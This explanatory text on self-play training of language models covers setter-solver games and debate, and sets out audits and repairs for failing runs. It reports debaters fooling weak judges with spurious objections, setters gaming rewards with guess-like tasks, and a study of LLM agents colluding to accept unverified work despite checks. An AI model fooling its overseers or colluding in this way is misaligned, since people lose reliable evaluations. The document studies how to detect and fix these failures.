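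Simpler forms of debate have had more testing, with mixed results. In early experiments, people judged short debates about a text they couldn't read in full, and the debates didn't make them more accurate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) notes that later work found debate effective with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. Hammond and Adam-Day describe 2024 tests by Kenton and colleagues in which debate beat consultancy, where a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. Debate had a much smaller advantage over a judge working alone.

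Those models had no training in debate. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Arnesen and colleagues found in 2024 that self-play training improved the judge's accuracy. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters by reinforcement learning on mathematics, with a weaker language model as the judge. The debater that proposed solutions became more accurate, but its critic learned to win by fooling the judge with spurious objections.

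The critic's success wasn't collusion, since every point it gained was one its opponent lost. But even with opposed rewards, a debater gains by exploiting the judge. The other debater can expose a false objection, but only if the judge understands the reply. If the judge makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly, debaters will learn to exploit it in training, much as a trained setter learns to pose questions on which the majority vote is wrong. One proposed remedy is a jury of different models, which would be less likely to share a weakness.

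The difference in strength between judge and debaters also limits how well debate works. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate at a given difference in skill, but the rates for all four fell as the supervised model became stronger.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* concludes that people benefit from debate in a way that weaker models don't. This is a problem for self-play, where a model has to judge most of the debates because people can't read so many. Designers who rely on a model judge can include questions with known answers throughout training, and stop training when the judge's errors on them start to favour one style of argument.

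## Testing whether a running game still teaches

The players' rewards are a poor guide to whether a game is still working. In their search game, Lu and colleagues trained one solver against a fixed setter. The solver's reward climbed to about 0.9, but its accuracy on two sets of outside questions rose at first and then fell. When they trained both players, the solver's reward dipped late in training while its accuracy on those questions kept improving.

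A designer therefore needs other measurements. Seven checks cover most of the failures described so far: reading some tasks, plotting the solve rates, rechecking the answer keys, counting near-copies, tracking how many tasks pass the gate, testing the solver on held-out problems, and giving the tasks to a different solver.

### An invented training log

The log below is invented. The setter writes Python programs, the solver predicts their outputs, and the setter earns the Absolute Zero reward. At two points in training, the designer draws 1,000 tasks that passed the gate and has the solver attempt each eight times.

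| Measurement | Step 100 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Solver's average solve rate | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Setter's average reward | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Answer keys that a fresh run of the program confirms | 99% | 99% |
| Near-copies, judged by wording | 6% | 8% |
| Proposed tasks that pass the gate | 61% | 93% |
| Solver's accuracy on 500 held-out programs | 58.4% | 57.8% |
| Solve rate of a similar solver from another run | 0.44 | 0.25 |
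| Solve rate of a much larger model | 0.81 | 0.26 |

This setter has learned to write four-way guesses, like the scrambled-arithmetic programs described earlier, and the solver has made no visible progress for 500 steps. The first two rows alone could be misread as a setter keeping ahead of an improving solver.

### Reading tasks and plotting solve rates

The designer should read some tasks chosen at random and some that earned the setter the most reward. If one task in ten is bad, a random sample of 20 will contain none of the bad ones 12% of the time, and a random sample of 50 only 0.5% of the time. Reading can catch trivial wrappers, questions with two answers and pointless "or" statements. In the invented run, a reader would soon notice that most programs scramble a number and return a remainder modulo four. Reading is less likely to catch wrong answers to hard questions, or a slow loss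 of variety across thousands of tasks.

Solve rates cover far more tasks, but eight attempts give only a rough estimate for any single task. If the true rate is *p*, the standard error of the estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/8), which is 0.18 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.15 when *p* is 0.25. A task with three successes has a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 76%. Even a task with no successes could have a true rate of 31%.

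The spread across many tasks is more informative.

| Correct attempts out of eight | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks at step 100 | 210 | 110 | 95 | 90 | 85 | 85 | 90 | 95 | 140 |
| Tasks at step 600 | 104 | 262 | 315 | 205 | 86 | 24 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The second row looks like a reasonable mixture of hard and moderate tasks, but luck alone could produce it. If the true solve rates have mean *m* and variance V, and the attempts are independent, the measured rates have variance

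*m*(1 − *m*)/8 + (7/8)V.

At step 600, the measured variance is 0.0235 and the first term is 0.0234, so V is close to zero and all 1,000 tasks have nearly the same true solve rate. At step 100, the measured variance is 0.129 and the first term is 0.031, so V is about 0.11. The true solve rates then have a standard deviation of 0.33, which means the tasks are a mix of difficulties.

If a plot of solve rates shows that tasks have nearly identical rates close to the setter's ideal, this suggests that either the solver is guessing or the setter has tunnel vision and keeps adjusting one source of difficulty. The plot also shows when solve rates pile up at 0 or 1, as they do when the solver has become too predictable. It can't distinguish hard tasks from wrongly marked ones, or useful tasks from useless ones.

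### Answer keys, copies and the gate

The designer can find wrongly marked tasks by comparing a sample of answer keys with a source outside the game, and should check tasks with different solve rates separately. In *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a setter and a solver with separate weights. The setter read a passage from a collection of mathematical texts, then wrote a question and its answer. Zhang and colleagues checked samples of these answers against GPT-5 mini's.

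| Solver's success rate on the question | Setter's answer agreed with GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| Above 20% but below 100% | 73% |
| 20% or less | 31% |

A reward that rises with difficulty would have favoured the questions with the worst answer keys. Zhang and colleagues gave the setter no reward for questions at or below 20%, and trained the solver only on the middle group.

This check also detects a solver that earns reward by agreeing with itself. In the leak experiment described earlier, the gap between reward and true accuracy widened well before held-out accuracy fell. But the check detects no problem in the invented run, because a task that asks the solver to guess a program's output can still have a correct answer key.

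Near-copies are harder to count than they seem. *G-Zero* (2026) groups the questions in each batch by shared wording and penalises repetition, much as R-Zero does. The group sizes can also be used for an audit, but not if the setter trains against them, as R-Zero's misleading penalty showed. An audit should use a different measure from the reward, such as the similarity of the solutions, and compare new tasks with old ones as well as with the current batch.

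The check should also compare the setter's tasks with the source documents and the held-out problems. Zhang and colleagues found that 40% to 49% of their setter's questions between steps 40 and 200 came directly from the passages it had read. Copied exercises can still be useful for training, but copied held-out problems make the held-out score meaningless. Counting copies misses a useless idea repeated in different forms. The guessing programs in the log use different names, constants and operations, so only 8% count as copies.

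The share of tasks that pass the gate shows when the setter's output has changed, but not whether it has improved. In the system of Zhang and colleagues, the setter was improving as this share rose from about 15% to more than 35%, since the proportion of correct keys among all its questions also rose, from 50% to 59%. In the invented run, the share also rises, but because scrambled arithmetic rarely crashes.

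A fall in the share of wrong predictions is just as ambiguous. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) had a four-billion-parameter model write Lua programs and train on the ones whose outputs it predicted wrongly. In one series of four runs, the share it got wrong fell from 89% to 44%, and exam scores stopped improving in two runs. In the next series, which used a slightly looser rule for choosing programs, the share fell to about half, and scores on the same exam kept improving in all four runs.

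### Testing on held-out problems

Testing the solver on held-out problems of the kind it trains on shows whether it is still learning. With 500 problems and an accuracy of about 58%, each score in the log has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The solver could have improved between steps 100 and 600, but only slightly.

The choice of problems can badly distort this test. Schröder's first exam consisted of 889 programs that the original model had failed to predict in four attempts. After one round of training, the number of correct answers rose from 12 to between 92 and 131. Schröder then drew a new exam of 2,340 programs without selecting for failure. Average accuracy on it rose only from 8.3% to 8.7% after the first round, then to 13.8% and 16.7% after the next two.

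The first exam exaggerated the early progress because the original model could hardly do worse on it. Any new solver will get some of its problems right, even if it fails others that the original could solve. On the fresh exam, the first-round solvers' accuracy was 37 points lower on the problems that the original model had answered correctly and 4 points higher on the rest. The second group was much larger, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

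A significance test on two solvers can mislead as well. Schröder retrained several solvers on the same data with a different random seed. In one pair, the retrained solver was right and the original wrong on 87 programs, while the reverse happened on 57. A standard test gives a *p*-value of 0.008 for this difference, although only the seed had changed. To judge a training method, a designer needs several runs.

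Held-out accuracy also doesn't show whether the solver has gained a new ability. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, gave the Absolute Zero Reasoner and its original model many attempts at each problem. The trained model was more likely to find a solution within a few attempts, while the original did better with many, though this last difference wasn't statistically significant. Schröder's solvers averaged 16.7% when they had to answer immediately, but the untrained model got at least 47.3% when it could reason first. In both cases, training may mainly have made existing abilities easier to use.

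### Giving the tasks to another solver

A solver from outside the training loop gives a fixed point of comparison for questions written at different stages. In *π-Play* (2026), one fixed solver scored 57.1 on questions the setter wrote at step 50 and 45.1 on questions from step 150. Chae and colleagues tested both the original and the trained model on 800 questions drawn from different stages of training, and both did worse on the later ones.

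Both teams conclude that the setters were writing harder questions, which is plausible. But in the invented log, another solver's success rate also falls, from 0.44 to 0.25, because the tasks have become guesses. Comparing the solver with the larger model helps distinguish these explanations. The larger model does much better at step 100 but no better at step 600. When extra ability makes no difference, the tasks probably depend on luck or missing information, or have wrong answer keys.

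If an equally able outside solver does much worse than the solver in the game, the players may be relying on a private code. If it does much better, the setter may have found a weakness specific to the game's solver, which could be worth training on. Solvers built from the same original model may share blind spots, so the outside solver should come from another model family where possible.

A useless but valid theorem would pass this check because any competent solver can prove it. To detect such tasks, the designer has to train a fresh solver on a sample of the game's tasks and see whether it gets better at the reference tasks. This takes more compute but measures teaching directly.

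### Whether training the setter helped

A solver may improve for reasons that have little to do with training the setter. To measure the effect of that training, the designer repeats the run with a frozen setter, keeping the gate and the number of solver updates the same. Zhang and colleagues did this with six models. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, starting after a short round of training on the required format.

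| Model | Before self-play | Frozen setter | Trained setter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 6.0 | 9.1 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 14.1 | 21.6 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 19.2 | 24.0 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 24.6 | 36.1 | 38.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 22.2 | 32.7 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 41.5 | 46.8 | 51.2 |

The trained setter did better every time, by 2.4 points on average, but the frozen setter provided between half and nine-tenths of each gain. Zhang and colleagues appear to have run each version once. The 1.7-billion-parameter solver's score on MATH-500, one of the benchmarks, fluctuated between 61% and 67% late in training. The table lists its best score, 66.7%, but the frozen version's 64.0% is also within that range. The largest model gives the strongest evidence, with a 7-point difference on MATH-500. Six results in the same direction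 would be unlikely if training the setter did nothing.

Other comparisons range from a clear benefit to none. Lu and colleagues raised their model's average from 41.5 to 44.2 with a fixed setter and to 49.5 with a trained one. In *SCOPE* (2026), which uses tasks without a single right answer, the solver gained 3.4 points over three rounds when the setter kept training. It gained 0.8 when the setter stopped training after the first round, and the tasks became too easy.

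Zhao and colleagues found a difference of only 1.4 points and concluded that training the setter might not be the most important part of their system. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, leaving out setter training also did less harm than leaving out solver training. *CompassPlay* and the paper by Bailey and colleagues add the theorem-proving comparisons described earlier.

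Chae and colleagues call the setter the critical component of the Absolute Zero Reasoner, but they don't report the comparison needed to support this. When they froze the setter of a three-billion-parameter model, the model's outputs stayed more varied, but they didn't report its accuracy. They also changed the setter's reward to peak when the solver succeeds half the time, and accuracy fell by 2%. A similar change had raised scores in *SPICE*, whose setter worked from documents.

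In a student course project, training the setter did harm. A half-billion-parameter solver had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The setter was a tiny separate network that chose how many numbers to use and how large to make them, and its reward was *s*(1 − *s*) plus a small bonus for variety.

| Source of problems | Solver's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Existing problem set | 59.0% |
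| Random settings | 49.4% |
| Hand-designed schedule from easy to hard | 44.1% |
| Trained setter | 40.5% |

The setter ended up using a single hard setting, and the solver got worse the longer it trained. A larger bonus for variety raised accuracy to about 51%. When half of each batch also came from the existing set, accuracy rose to 58.3%. These were single runs, some of which stopped early, and the test had only 50 problems. The existing set also resembled the test, which gave it an advantage. The project is therefore weak evidence about setters in general, but the collapse onto one setting is clear and fits the theory.

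Schröder ran the most careful comparison, with four runs per condition, but did not train the setter with reward. Programs from successively improved models led to 16.7% accuracy, compared with 14.6% for the same number of programs from the original model. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 4.6 points, so it is unclear whether the improved models wrote better tasks. The runs with improved models also used 57% more training steps.

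These results disagree partly because the comparisons differ. Zhao and colleagues' untrained setter shares its weights with the solver, so it changed whenever the solver trained. Lu and colleagues describe theirs as producing a static set of tasks. An untrained setter with separate weights can't change, but Zhang and colleagues gave their frozen setters a steady supply of new passages. Training the setter matters more once a fixed setter's tasks have become easy, as in *SCOPE*. It does harm if the setter's tasks become less varied, as in the student project.

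A designer could therefore begin with a frozen setter and plenty of outside material, and train the setter only when too few of its tasks still challenge the solver. This would also heed Wei and colleagues' warning against training a setter until it finds its dominant strategy.

### What survives when the reward or a partner changes

If an audit finds a problem, two possible repairs are removing the incentive and replacing one player. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether either is enough when language-model agents have already begun to collude. The experiments use a version of the game in *PROVE*, where two agents check each other's work but can't send the complete logs that the acceptance rule requires. As before, the reward usually favours accepting the work anyway.

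Cahyono tested GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. For each model, 15 pairs of agents played until each pair had two episodes in which both agents accepted unverified work. Cahyono saved each pair's history at that point and resumed it under different conditions. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted unverified work.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
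|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unverified acceptance costs 10 points, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Reward continues, both agents replaced | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

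When one agent was replaced after the reward stopped, joint collusion ended only because the new agent always refused to take part. The old agent still accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts for the three models respectively. When the reward continued, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs with one old agent, compared with 2 of 15 runs with two new agents. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. Collusion returned in every DeepSeek run, even when both agents were new.

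Apart from wiping both memories, the most effective repair was to remove the original cause, the message limit. Once Cahyono lifted it so that complete logs could get through, the colluding agents accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. The penalty was much less effective, although the agents might have responded differently over more than four episodes.

### From remembered habits to trained ones

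No weights changed in these experiments. The agents' habit of colluding was in the text of their earlier episodes, so deleting that text removed the habit completely. In a smaller test with five GPT-6-Luna pairs, agents that could remember only their last five episodes stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. Clearing the prompt wouldn't remove a habit that a setter or solver had acquired through training.

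In training, stopping the reward leaves a model's habits in place because nothing updates its weights, but a corrected reward does update them. In *PROVE*, training with a suitable reward nearly eliminated collusion, which the penalty didn't do for any of Cahyono's three models.

Replacing a partner has also had different effects on trained players. Cahyono cites earlier research in which pricing programs trained by Q-learning stopped colluding when they met a new rival, because each had adapted to its training partner. A private code between a setter and a solver might break down in the same way, but a general habit, such as writing trivial tasks, could survive a change of partner. *Sticky Collusion* therefore suggests tests to run on trained models, but its percentages don't predict what those tests will find.

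### Changing the reward, rolling back or restarting

Nobody seems to have directly compared these three repairs in a game between a setter and a solver, so we have to choose between them mostly by reasoning about how training works.

Changing the reward and continuing training keeps everything the solver has learned. The new reward might be the measured improvement that Sundaram and colleagues used, or a stricter check on the answers. This works only if the players still behave well some of the time, because reinforcement learning strengthens outputs the model already produces. Chae and colleagues prove that updates of this kind can't raise an answer's probability from zero. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but if a solver answers 0 on all eight attempts, the update has nothing to compare, whatever the reward.

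In that case the designer has to roll back to a checkpoint from before the collapse. The audit's record of the gap between reward and true accuracy helps to date the collapse. The designer should also restore the store of past tasks, because a setter that reads bad examples may keep imitating them. If the designer rolls back only one player, the other may draw it into the same habit. If the reward or the gate stays the same, the failure will probably return, as it did for the fresh DeepSeek pairs.

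Restarting from the original model discards the trained weights but can keep the tasks. In one of Schröder's series, each round continued training the same added weights, and two of four runs improved in every round. The next series restarted from the original model each round and trained on all the programs collected so far. All four runs improved in every round on the same exam, which had exaggerated early progress. Schröder also changed the amount of data and how the model selected it, so the restart may not explain the better result. Restarting was also reasonable only because an interpreter had supplied the answers. Restarting on tasks with wrong answers would teach the same mistakes.

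In the invented run, the solver is about as good as it was at step 100, so the designer can keep it. The designer should restore the setter from an earlier checkpoint and remove the guessing programs from its store. The setter also needs a reward that it can't get through guesses, such as one given only when the larger model clearly outperforms the solver. With eight attempts per model, luck would often produce such a gap, so both models should make more attempts at any task about to receive a high reward.
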